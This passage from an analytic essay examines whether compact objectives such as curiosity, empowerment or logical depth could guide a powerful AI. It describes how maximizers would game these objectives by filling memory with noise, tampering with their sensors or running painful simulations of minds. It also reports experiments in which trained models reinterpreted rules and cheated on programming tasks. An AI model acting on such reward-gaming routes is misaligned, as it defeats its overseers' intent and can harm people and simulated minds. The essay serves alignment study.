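For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. There is no proof that the coffee really becomes complex in the version where particles trade places. A compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity, because a better compression program might find a shorter description.

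The choice of coarse-graining therefore decided whether one of the two cups appeared to become complex at all. Aaronson and colleagues reply that such choices are less arbitrary than they look. Averaging over nearby cells makes sense because particles interact with their neighbors and observers notice large features more easily than small ones. This is a good defense of the measure as a tool for physics, but it is less reassuring if a powerful agent is trying to raise the score, because the agent can look for whatever patterns remain after the averaging.

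Blurring doesn't remove random noise if the noise comes in large enough blocks. Suppose an agent divides a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells into blocks of 10 × 10 and fills each block with cream or coffee by coin toss. If the blur averages over only a few cells, the result still contains about 10,000 bits. In the simulations, the peak complexity of real mixing grew in proportion to the width of the cup. The information in random blocks grows with the cup's area, so in a large enough cup they score higher than real mixing.

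### Who treats complexity as a value

Vidal and Delahaye make the most direct case for complexity as an intrinsic value. They derive from it duties to preserve complex things, to create more of them, and to support whatever preserves or creates them. Composing a symphony creates complexity, recording the symphony helps preserve it, and founding a music library supports both. On this view, murder is wrong because it destroys a richly structured being, and happiness is valuable because it helps people survive and build things.

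Copies add very little depth, so burning one of a hundred copies of a book is a much smaller loss than burning the last one. Vidal and Delahaye count this as an advantage because it explains why people take special care of endangered species. It also requires a choice about how to add up depth. A second library with the same books adds almost nothing to the depth of the world as a whole, but it doubles the total if each library is counted separately. Vidal and Delahaye also consider raising the lowest score, raising the highest, or maximizing the product of all scores. They leave the choice open and reply that any theory of value faces it.

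That is true, but the problem is worse for depth than for happiness, because redrawing a boundary can change the total depth but doesn't make anyone happier. Bennett describes two strings that each look like coin tosses but yield a deep string when combined bit by bit. If the strings are stored on two discs, their total depth is almost zero if we measure the discs separately but large if we measure them together.

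Applied strictly, the theory also gives a genius more value than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by giving everyone equal rights, which they consider most compatible with democracy and "global social efficiency". They defend equality mainly by its results, so the defense would fail if inequality produced more complexity. They reason the same way about dictatorships, saying that dictatorships would be preferable if they were better at preserving and creating complexity, but they believe dictatorships are worse at this.

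Hector Zenil also proposes an ethical framework based on computation. He argues that frameworks nobody can fully compute are desirable because they give direction without a fixed endpoint, and that restricted versions could guide everyday decisions. But he adds that AI should adopt only a framework that humans are willing to adopt, which puts human agreement ahead of any measure of complexity.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics is related but doesn't require maximizing bits. Floridi holds that everything that exists can be regarded as an informational object and deserves at least minimal respect, which other considerations may override. He calls the destruction or corruption of such objects "entropy", by which he means a moral evil, not the physical quantity. His theory gives people a reason to avoid needless destruction but no formula for choosing between, for example,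 a forest and a city.

Others discuss such quantities without recommending them as goals. Bennett, Aaronson and their colleagues want to explain how structure arises in nature. Tegmark doubts that maximizing any quantity physics can define would keep humanity alive. He rejects entropy because maximizing it generally leads to a uniform, unchanging universe. He also doubts that more consciousness is always better, since by that measure ten billion people in unbearable pain might count for more than nine billion happy ones.

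His general argument applies to complexity, although it is not among the quantities he lists. Humans are a historical accident and probably not the best solution to any problem that physics can define. An AI that maximized a quantity defined by physics could therefore probably improve its score by replacing humans.

### Noise and calculations that nobody reads

An agent that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would fill all available memory with random bits, because they are more complex by this measure than a library of books taking up the same amount of memory.

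Measuring connections between distant parts of the world doesn't solve the problem. Bennett considered measuring how much information one part of an object gives about another, but found that hitting a piece of glass with a hammer produces a lot of it, because the broken surfaces match. Copying random DNA and stirring it produces even more. Aaronson and colleagues discuss a similar measure, how much information a region's past gives about its future. This score stays high in fully mixed coffee if only one particle moves at a time, because the random arrangement hardly changes. An agent could maximize the first measure by copying noise and the second by keeping noise from changing.

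Maximizing logical depth would not favor noise, but it would favor slow calculations. Suppose a computer scrambles a number with an encryption rule, then keeps scrambling the result, writing down the current 256-bit result after every trillion steps until it has a million bits. This takes about 3,900 results and 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. A program of perhaps 20,000 bits can reproduce the record. If the rule has no shortcut, that program must repeat the whole calculation, and any much faster program must contain most of the results. The record is then very deep, and waiting two trillion steps between results makes it twice as deep without making it longer. Bennett himself argues that computers could produce deep objects efficiently with functions of this kind, if such functions exist.

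Vidal and Delahaye present Bitcoin's transaction record as a real example of a link between logical depth and value. Computers add to this record by guessing numbers until one passes a test. The numbers that pass are evidence that somebody did a lot of computing, and they help protect the record against forgery. But people value the protection and the money, and would gladly do without the guessing.

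An agent that maximized depth would have reason to turn forests and cities into computers for such calculations. The duty to preserve complex things would count against this, but Vidal and Delahaye say that preserving may sometimes matter less than creating. The agent could also preserve much of a forest's depth without keeping the forest because, as Bennett notes, even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolution.

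People would be in a similar position, because most of their depth is shared. Bennett remarks that the first bacterium in a bottle of nutrients adds a great deal of complexity, while the many descendants that soon fill the bottle add very little. If depth were proportional to the length of a history, 40 years of one person's life would add about one part in 100 million to the 4 billion years of evolution that all people share. Depth isn't strictly proportional to time, and Vidal and Delahaye are right that every person's experiences are unique. But a computer could probably add the same number of steps with far fewer resources.

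Proponents could answer that scientists and artists deserve support because they keep creating new complexity. This protects people only while they create it better than machines do, which would be hard to sustain against a calculation that never stops.

### Complexity that matters to somebody

A natural fix is to count complexity only if it matters to some observer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat interest this way, as a relation between an object and what an observer already knows. An observer who can't repeat the calculation can't tell the scrambled record from noise, so its complexity would not count, and this removes the most obvious unintended maximum.

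But an agent could then create observers. If any observer counts, it could build simple programs that treat scrambled records as important and have enough time to decode them. If only humans count, it could change what they care about. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who considers the value of a physical constant important, and who therefore tends to find a higher effective complexity in the universe than one who treats the value as an accident. An agent could raise its score by teaching people to treat more accidents as important, down to the position of every pebble on a beach.

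A designer could instead fix the observer in advance. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe systems that use a language model to judge what humans would find interesting, since the model has learned human tastes from what people have written. They say this works in practice, but doubt that it would work in areas people haven't explored. A powerful agent would spend much of its time there. It would also maximize the model's ratings, so it would have reason to search for objects the model mistakenly rates highly.

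Something can also matter to people because they hate it. A war is complicated and matters enormously to everyone in it. The designer would therefore have to count only what people welcome, and how much they welcome something has little to do with its complexity. Vidal and Delahaye concede that people often prefer an easy novel to a demanding one, but reply that they might still save the last copy of the demanding one. Some people would, but many parents would rather save a recording of their child's first words. A measure of what people welcome would give the agent most of what it needed to make such choices. The agent would then use complexity mainly to choose the more intricate of two things that people welcomed equally.

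## Are these objectives shorter than human values once fully written out?

Compact objectives are attractive largely because they seem to avoid the long and difficult job of writing down everything people value. Whether they do depends on how much must be added to each formula to specify it fully.

### What each formula leaves out

In the table, "short" means the designer can add the item in a few lines without deciding what matters. "Judgment" means the formula needs the item, and choosing it partly decides what the agent will care about. "Repair" means the formula works without the item, but ruling out an outcome the proposers didn't want requires the designer to judge what matters.

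| Addition | Compression progress | Information gain | Empowerment | Human empowerment | Causal path entropy | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference computer or prior | Short | Short | Short | Short | Short | Short |
| Model class | Short | Short | Short | Judgment | Short | Not needed |
| Sensors or other measurements | Short | Short | Judgment | Judgment | Judgment | Short |
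| Boundary of the agent or object | Short | Short | Short | Repair | Short | Judgment |
| Horizon and discount | Short | Short | Short | Judgment | Short | Short |
| Coarse-graining | Repair | Repair | Repair | Judgment | Judgment | Repair |
| Whose knowledge or options count | Short | Short | Short | Judgment | Short | Repair |

A short addition to an objective can still have a large effect. Choosing one of 1,024 time horizons takes only 10 bits, but the choice can determine whether an agent that maximizes path entropy spends years building machines first. The model class for information gain has a short description only if it includes every computable environment. A designer who lists the hypotheses by hand also decides what the agent can learn.

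Human empowerment requires the most judgments. Heitzig and Potham leave the designer to decide, among other things, who counts as human and how much weight to give the least powerful. To settle who counts, the designer needs a general rule for recognizing people, and it has to handle embryos, the dead and perhaps copies of human minds. A list would take 33 gigabytes, since giving each of 8 billion people a separate number takes 33 bits per person, and it would be out of date within a second.

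Compression progress and information gain can be defined without judgments, so a few pages of code could probably specify either in full. That is almost certainly shorter than any direct description of human values. But the objectives stay this short only if the designer accepts whatever they lead to. A designer who wants the AI to pursue science instead of encrypted streams must also specify how to recognize data worth compressing.

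### Connecting a goal to the world

The terms in a formula have to refer to either the agent's own data or the outside world. Both options cause difficulties, which are known as the grounding problem.

An agent whose goal is about its own data has a reason to control its sensors, as with the delusion box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program intelligent enough to make its sensors always report a win. Compression progress, information gain and the original version of empowerment are all about the agent's data. Information gain resists this cheating fairly well, but an empowerment maximizer might settle for controlling what it sees in a mirror.

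The designer could instead give the program a utility of 1 for winning positions on the actual board. The program would then gain nothing by changing its sensors. But Everitt and Hutter point out that someone has to write this utility function by hand, and that it has to work with the program's internal representation of the board. If a neural network spreads that representation over millions of numbers, the designer may not know which of them stand for the king.

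A goal about the world must also still make sense when the agent's understanding of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means a model of what exists.

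He proposes translating between the old and new models so that each can simulate the other as accurately as possible. To predict the result of a move in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back. It looks for the translation that makes these predictions, and those about its sensors, most accurate.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one and split the new corridor's middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large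 models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Path entropy and logical depth can be recalculated in any model, so they seem to avoid the crisis, but the result may change completely. Suppose an agent can tend a garden with eight equally likely futures, worth 3 bits of path entropy, or a sealed tank of gas that it thinks has only one. The agent then learns better physics and can distinguish 1,024 equally likely futures for the gas, worth 10 bits. It leaves the garden for the tank, although only its knowledge has changed. To prevent this, the designer would have to say in advance which future discoveries should count.

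Hibbard proposes describing the relevant objects in terms that the agent can match to whatever model it later learns. A designer might describe a person by name, address, appearance and photographs. The agent would learn about its environment before it started pursuing its goal. If nothing in its model matched the description, it would fail or keep searching. Hibbard accepts that this makes the goal longer and that it can't work in every environment, because the designer has to know roughly what the environment contains. An objective that includes people therefore can't have the full universality that proponents of compact objectives hoped for.

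### The argument that human values are complex

Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* defends the thesis that human values have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the thesis as a claim about AI: a goal that takes little data to describe, and that doesn't tell the AI to learn more from people, will not lead to acceptable results. The argument has several steps:

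1. People value many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.
2. These values don't reduce to one another. A weak AI that maximizes happiness might give people more freedom because freedom makes them happier. A powerful one could make brains as happy as possible without any freedom.
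3. Many items on the list have no short definition either. Someone who asks for "worthwhile happiness" has to rule out simple programs that receive high rewards, then brains with wires in their pleasure centers, and then people living in simulations with imaginary friends. None of these corrections follows from the earlier ones.
4. An almost complete description may be nearly worthless. An AI could get every detail of a good life right except that somebody has to be there to experience it.

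Arbital also argues more generally that attempts at a short description should be expected to fail because most strings can't be compressed. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be produced by a program of 990 bytes or less. This is true but gives weak support, because human values were not chosen at random.

The first three steps are more persuasive. They make it unlikely that any formula proposed so far contains everything people value, but they don't prove that no formula could. Arbital concedes that settling the question would require a theory of what makes something valuable.

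An agent that aims only for complexity may produce things that nobody values, even though people value many complex things and complexity might seem to be what the items on Frankena's list have in common. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity based moral values* compares aiming for complexity to making one's beliefs consistent. True beliefs are consistent, but someone who aims only for consistency may change a true belief to fit a false one.

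According to Arbital, finding the truth has a short core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and adjust them to the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for problems such as finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and people could later use the same abilities to discover relativity. Arbital argues that values have no such core, so an AI that handles some moral problems well may fail at new ones. Knowledge may look promising as a compact objective because the rules for acquiring it are short, but that doesn't show that truth is the only thing worth having.

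A short formula can seem to say a lot because people fill in what it leaves out. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine that makes any specified outcome more likely. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he tells the machine to increase her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would never have considered either plan, because a rescuer already knows that the mother should be alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified.

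Readers of a compact objective fill in its gaps with their own values. When they read "keep options open", they think of careers, friendships and journeys, not of a disk that can store trillions of different patterns. The formula therefore seems to cover what they care about, but an agent that follows it has only the formula, without the values readers added.

One commenter on Arbital doubts that the length of human values makes much practical difference. Even if everybody wanted nothing but diamonds, they wouldn't be ready to commit forever to one definition of a diamond. The commenter sees only one possible exception, the view that complexity should be maximized. But its supporters aren't ready to commit either, because they would first have to choose between measures of complexity that rank the same objects differently.

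### Pointing at people instead of describing them

Even if the complexity thesis is true, an AI might have the short goal of finding out what people value and then acting on it. Identifying a person takes much less information than describing everything they think. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, however complicated its owner is.

Arbital accepts that instructions for learning human values could be much shorter than the values themselves, but says that as of 2017 no formal proposal of this kind had survived criticism. The instructions have to specify which people count, what to do when they disagree and how to treat their mistakes. They also have to prevent the AI from changing people to make their values easier to satisfy. Human empowerment as an objective raises most of these questions too.

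Everitt and Hutter try to solve part of the problem. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about what its user values. If it rates a certain chess position as equally likely to be good or bad, it should expect a good report half the time. But if it plans to tamper with the sensor, it expects a good report every time. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, so it can't tamper with the sensor, and the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden ways of tampering. The designer still has to supply a prior over everything the user might value, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

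One could also specify human values by describing the process that produced them. Arbital describes a short program that would rerun evolution many times until a species similar to humans appears. Running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and destroy billions of thinking beings.

The human genome contains a shorter record of that process. Its roughly 3.1 billion letters, at 2 bits each, come to about 775 megabytes. Apart from whatever the cell and the womb contribute, the values people are born with can't take up more than that, and they probably take up much less, because most of the genome has other functions. But this limit doesn't apply to what people learn. Schmidhuber estimates that a person takes in about 300 trillion bits over a lifetime, nearly 50,000 times as much as the genome holds. Most of that doesn't affect anyone's values, but nobody knows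 how much does.

Even if adult values grow out of a few simple drives, as Cannell argues, a full description of those values could still be long. A short learning program trained on a large dataset can produce a large neural network, and reproducing that network requires the dataset as well as the program. Likewise, an AI that started from the same drives but had different experiences would probably end up with different values.

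### "Be kind" and "be curious"

Language models already contain a good deal of this library. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made human values much easier to specify, because a person could describe an outcome, ask the model whether it was good and usually get a sensible answer. He claimed that these answers came close to giving programmers their first usable function for judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He didn't claim that the model cared about human values.

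If Barnett is right, compact objectives lose much of their advantage in length. Suppose a model has learned a million concepts. Picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, so "be kind" is as short an instruction as "be curious". The instruction to be curious also relies on human concepts, because a language model would interpret it using what people have written about curiosity, not Orseau's formula. In people's writing, curiosity usually comes with some respect for others. Someone who tells a model to be curious and likes the result may be seeing the effect of human values that the instruction didn't mention.

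Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the older argument. Yudkowsky said he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people would approve of. He thought making an AI want a complicated thing was much harder than making it able to predict that thing. In May 2024, he added a note to his post about wishes, saying that the post concerns how complicated human values are, not whether an AI could understand them. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of believing an AI would fail to understand people. He had argued that older writings presented specifying values as difficult in its own right.

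Another critic in the discussion objected that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask what is good would also be short. Someone replied that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the situation, while a model built into the AI could follow everything the AI was considering. This is a good reply about speed and context, but it doesn't show that the model's answers would stay reliable if a powerful AI searched for the outcome the model rated highest.

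The answer also depends on what "human values" means. If it means the values people state when asked, language models represent them fairly well. But it could also mean what people would want after learning more and thinking for a very long time, and no record of that exists for a model to learn from. Barnett considers the values people state a good enough standard, at least for avoiding catastrophe.

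Another comment in the discussion weakens the case for any short instruction. As a model learns more about the world, every goal takes fewer bits to specify, including the bad ones. If kindness and pleasing the trainers both take 20 bits, the short description of kindness is no reason to expect training to select it.

More recent contributions accept that language models have made goals easier to state, but differ on how much this helps. *Alignment is proven tractable*, another LessWrong post, argues that people can now partly convey their intentions to a machine, so the problem of giving an AI the right values is tractable, though not solved. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that models learn concepts such as honesty early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. Natural selection could not make early humans pursue genetic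 fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. By contrast, *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, holds that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, however well people can describe it.

### Does training produce the goal someone wrote down?

An idealized agent such as AIXI checks every plan against its utility function, so writing down a goal is enough to instill it. But modern AI systems are neural networks, and their developers can only reward behavior and hope that the right goal develops.

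An agent's behavior during training may fit several goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes agents trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Agents with different goals can behave identically during training and then differ on adversarial code, which is designed to fool them. The paper proves that when two goals can't be distinguished in the training environment, training may produce the wrong one. The proof applies to goals of any length. For example, a robot rewarded for gaining information in a building where every room contains something new might end up with opening doors as its only goal.

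Experiments show that researchers can predict little about which goals an agent will learn, even when the goals are very short. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained simple agents to seek one object, or one object followed by another. They then placed the agents in new environments with two objects, such as a plus sign and a cross, and recorded which one the agents preferred. "Go to the plus sign" is about as short as a goal can be, yet the paper's starting point is that researchers lack a way to predict which goals will emerge from several stages of training.

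Short written instructions have done fairly well with language models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Sandipan Kundu and colleagues trained models with constitutions, which are written sets of principles. They compared detailed constitutions with a single principle that amounted to doing what is good for humanity. The model with the single principle behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings, but detailed principles gave developers more control over particular kinds of behavior. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot behavior based on science fiction, calls the one-line constitution "Do what is best for humanity" very effective and uses it as a baseline.

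*C3AI* (2025) found that a model trained on 15 principles scored 0.459 on one measure, compared with 0.455 for a model trained on all 58. The 15 were chosen partly because they overlapped little, so the result may only show that the longer list contained redundant principles.

These results suggest that a short instruction can work, but they don't show that the objective it refers to is short when fully written out. "Do what is best for humanity" can be brief because the model has already learned a great deal about what people consider good. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that a model interprets such a vague principle using its training data, which may favor some viewpoints, and that developers may not notice this until the model is in use. None of these experiments compared a human-centered principle with one about curiosity or complexity.

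Later training can change how a model applies a principle it has already learned. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that researchers had trained to follow a set of rules and then rewarded for answering certain harmful requests. The models seemed to retain the rules but wrote in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply to the request. Giving a reason for the original rules made little difference, although earlier research had found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them.

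The training did have some lasting effect. In another test, the researchers rewarded the models for cheating on programming tasks. On a different set of tasks, the models cheated only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, the comparison model. So training can instill a principle that survives some pressure against it but can still be reinterpreted. A one-word goal such as "curiosity" would be at least as easy to reinterpret, since it leaves more for the model to fill in.

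There is therefore no good evidence that short goals are easier to instill. It probably matters more whether the model already has the relevant concept and whether its training can distinguish that goal from similar ones. One practical advantage of a formula is that a program can sometimes calculate the reward without asking people. But the model may learn to pursue something that merely tended to earn the reward.

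### How the proposals rank

In the table, 1 is the simplest. The ranking for the full specification is based on how many judgments each formula needs, not counting repairs. The ranking for instilling is more tentative. Nobody has tested any of these quantities as the final goal of a powerful AI, so this ranking is based on how well a training program can calculate the reward.

| Proposal | Short formula | Short full specification | Easy to instill |
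|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | 1–5 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Information gain | 1–5 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Empowerment | 1–5 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Causal path entropy | 1–5 | 5 | 2–4 |
| Logical depth | 1–5 | 3–4 | 6 |
| Human empowerment | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Five of the formulas fit on a line, and the small differences in their length mean little. Human empowerment is the longest because it needs several more steps when there is more than one person to help. Compression progress is the easiest to turn into a reward, because a program only has to compare two file sizes. Information gain, empowerment and path entropy usually have to be estimated. Human empowerment also requires a model of how people behave, and no program can calculate logical depth exactly.

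Repairing the objectives would change their order in the middle column, perhaps completely. A version of compression progress that reliably favored science over encrypted streams might need a longer specification than empowerment. Human values would come last if someone had to write them out from scratch. But if a language model interprets the words, "be kind" needs no more writing than any of the six, and nothing in the training experiments suggests it would be harder to instill.

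## Would a future built for knowledge, options or complexity be worth anything?

A goal can be short, fully specified and easy to instill without being worth achieving. Moral philosophers ask which states of affairs are good in themselves. *Value Theory* (Hurka 2014), a survey of their answers, mentions a strict test, which is to imagine a universe that contains only the thing in question and ask whether that universe would be good. The test depends on people's considered judgments and can't convince anyone who judges differently. But an agent that maximizes one quantity would push the world toward containing little else, so a universe containing only that quantity is close to what the agent would produce if it succeeded.

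### The case for knowledge, freedom and order

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that four things are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. To defend virtue, he compared two worlds with equal pleasure, one with virtuous inhabitants and one with vicious ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains. A similar comparison supports knowledge. Suppose the people in two worlds are equally happy and equally kind, but in one they understand the stars, their bodies and their own history, while in the other they believe myths about all three. Most people would probably prefer the first world.

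According to Hurka, knowledge is appealing because it matches a mind to the world. This match is missing in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the pleasure of any activity while they do nothing. Many people say they would refuse to plug in.

Philosophers who value knowledge value some kinds more than others. Ross ranked general principles above isolated facts, and Hurka reports that many writers give the highest value to knowledge that covers many times and places and explains other things a person knows. Information gain doesn't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. Identifying the correct law among a million equally likely candidates yields about 20 bits, while learning which side each of a thousand pebbles landed on can yield a thousand bits. Compression progress comes closer to the philosophers' ranking because a general law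 saves bits on many records, but an encryption key also saves bits on many records.

The case for freedom is that having a choice matters apart from what one chooses. The philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do. People don't know what they will want or discover later, so they have reason to want options they can't yet name. The economist Amartya Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who has no food. Both go hungry, but the person fasting could eat. Sen uses the term "capabilities" for the things a person is really able to do or be. These arguments support human empowerment more than they support any of the other objectives.

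Sen also objected to measuring freedom by counting options. A choice among three options that a person finds bad, awful and gruesome gives them less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones, but empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, in both cases. Both writers are concerned with the freedom of people, so their arguments give no reason to want a machine to have trillions of bits of control over a disk.

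Hurka describes the view that a world with many animal species is better than one with a few, even if each species is equally valuable. Philosophers such as Hegel and F. H. Bradley held more generally that value comes from organic unity. A whole has more organic unity when its parts differ more and are more tightly connected. A block of ice has little because its parts are alike, and a heap of rubble has little because its parts are unconnected. Organic unity is therefore close to what measures of complexity are meant to capture, though nobody has a formula for it.

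The organic unity theory of value has trouble explaining why evil is bad. Hurka points out that a complex plan to hurt many people can be as well organized as a plan to help them, and that someone in pain can still be a well-organized whole. An agent that maximized organic unity might have no reason to avoid torture if the torture was intricately organized.

### A world with nobody to benefit

None of the six formulas contains a term for experience. A machine that feels nothing can save bits, eliminate hypotheses, control switches and produce deep strings. Even the formula for human empowerment counts only what people can achieve, not how anything feels to them.

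Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a complex society could lose everyone who matters. In his scenario, people copy their minds onto computers. To work more efficiently, the copies buy specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. The resulting society, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society", may contain structures smarter and more intricate than anything alive today, but no being whose welfare matters. He would count conscious machines with lives of their own as inhabitants. He compares the complex structures to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for people.

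In Bostrom's story, competition produces this society, but an agent that maximized logical depth could build one on purpose. A knowledge seeker could also fill a galaxy with telescopes and archives, with no one to read them. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* describes an agent that makes genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, and concludes that a universe without witnesses "might as well not be".

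Philosophers who value knowledge or beauty mostly agree that value depends on consciousness. McTaggart (1908) reported a large consensus that good and evil exist only in conscious beings and their states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross repeatedly insisted that only states of mind have value. He later replaced knowledge with intellectual activity in his list of goods, perhaps because only the activity is properly a state of consciousness. On that view, a complete theory of physics on an unread disk has no value in itself, but a student's struggle to understand a small part of it does.

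Defenders of complexity can find some support in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. But in the book's last chapter, "The Ideal", he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He also thought knowledge has little or no value by itself, although it adds immensely to the value of experiences that include it.

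Even if each structure had negligible value, the total could be large. If an intricate structure that no one sees is worth a billionth of a good human life, then 8 quintillion of them are worth as much as 8 billion good lives, and an AI that controlled a galaxy might build that many. This argument assumes that values can be added without limit, which also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Hurka lists this among the troubling results of addition. Someone who rejects it has no reason to accept that a galaxy of unseen structures would be so valuable.

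A powerful AI might be conscious even if its objective didn't require it. Yudkowsky says in *Value is Fragile* that he doesn't know whether something could make discoveries without having feelings. *Losing the Future*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that some kinds of deep thinking might naturally be conscious, but expects consciousness to be rare in such a future. Consciousness also isn't enough to make a life good. Bostrom imagines conscious workers who do nothing but dull, repetitive tasks, with no humor, love, games or friendship, and considers their world radically impoverished.

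In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to deserve moral consideration. A sea creature that experiences only a faint brightness may have no moral claim on anyone. A being with real desires might be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants, even if it feels nothing.

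If Mogensen is right, a knowledge seeker that really wanted information would benefit from getting it, so its world would have at least one beneficiary. But an agent that wanted paperclips would benefit from paperclips in the same way, so the argument gives no reason to prefer knowledge, options or complexity to any other goal. It might even favor agents with goals that are very easy to satisfy. Hurka notes that if satisfying a desire is good in itself, people should form intense desires that are bound to be satisfied, such as a desire that two plus two equal four.

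### Suffering that the objective doesn't count

A future could also contain far too much experience. An agent curious about minds has reason to build and test them. A crude model of a person may feel nothing, but one detailed enough to predict how someone reacts to grief might feel grief itself.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that machine minds with experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions could have moral status. They point out that the biological limits on how long people can live and how much joy they can feel may not apply to machines. The limits on suffering might not apply either. A program could run a million copies of a frightened mind at once, restart them whenever one breaks down, and delete them once it has produced a result. Bostrom has called this kind of harm "mind crime".

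Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent considers two theories of panic equally likely. It can put a million simulated people through a fire and learn for certain which theory is right, or watch them solve puzzles and become 99 percent sure. The fire yields 1 bit of information and the puzzles yield about 0.92. If the two tests require the same resources, the agent chooses the fire for the extra 0.08 bits, because its objective doesn't count the people's terror.

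Human scientists also cause suffering, and many people accept some of it for the sake of medicine. But a scientist can decide that a small improvement in accuracy isn't worth frightening anybody. The knowledge seeker can't make that judgment, because its objective has only one term. It has no preference for causing pain, and would use an unconscious model if that was equally informative and needed fewer resources. How much suffering it caused would therefore depend on whether accurate models of minds have to be conscious, which nobody knows.

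Information gain may be the most dangerous of these objectives because minds contain a great deal to learn, even though it seems like one of the more sensible proposals because it avoids the traps of encrypted streams and noisy screens. A universe full of encryption devices, random number generators or endless calculations would be worthless in itself but, as far as anyone can tell, painless, whereas one full of psychological experiments could be worse than an empty universe.

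Hurka's discussion of compassion suggests that the knowledge doesn't make up for the pain. He thinks compassion for someone's pain is good, but never as good as the pain is bad, since otherwise it would be better to have both than neither. The same reasoning seems to apply to understanding pain. It would be absurd to create agony so that somebody could know exactly what it is like. Knowledge that leads to a cure is different, but it is valuable mainly for the suffering it prevents, which a pure knowledge seeker doesn't count.

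### Can losing one value ruin everything?

*Value is Fragile* argues that a future can lose almost all its value if it lacks one important component. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that come with discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether they really happen, so it lives in its own experience machine. Yudkowsky doesn't require a good future to look human, and he pictures one as a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures.

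The argument depends on how values combine. If a good future has seven equally important parts, losing one would leave six-sevenths of its value if the parts add, and nothing if they multiply. Moore's views fall between these extremes. In *The Ideal* he imagines a person who forever enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which is real. He considers this much worse than enjoying the real thing, but elsewhere in the chapter he says that such mistaken enjoyment still includes great goods. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good, would see no loss.

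Consciousness is therefore the strongest example of a component whose loss would ruin everything. Boredom is a less convincing example, because some people happily play the same game thousands of times, and it isn't obvious that the thousandth time is worthless. If the mind in Yudkowsky's example forgot each experience before the next one began, every repetition might feel as good as the first.

The argument would also prove too much if it treated every small difference in values as fatal, because each person would then have to regard a future shaped by a neighbor's values as nearly worthless. Yudkowsky says that only some losses would be this destructive. Two neighbors may disagree about how much art or solitude a good life needs, but both probably want the future to contain someone who can live a good life.

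Compact objectives fail because they keep one or two values and drop nearly everything else, whereas the minds in Yudkowsky's examples each lack only one. The table shows which features of a good future each formula directly rewards.

| Feature | Compression progress | Information gain | Empowerment | Human empowerment | Causal path entropy | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes, but new keys are enough | Yes, while there is more to learn | No | No | Unpredictability is enough | Partly, since copies add little |
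| True beliefs | No | Yes, the agent's | No | No | No | No |
| Freedom to choose | No | No | The agent's only | Yes, people's | No | No |
| Enjoyment | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Concern for others | No | No | No | Only for their power | No | No |

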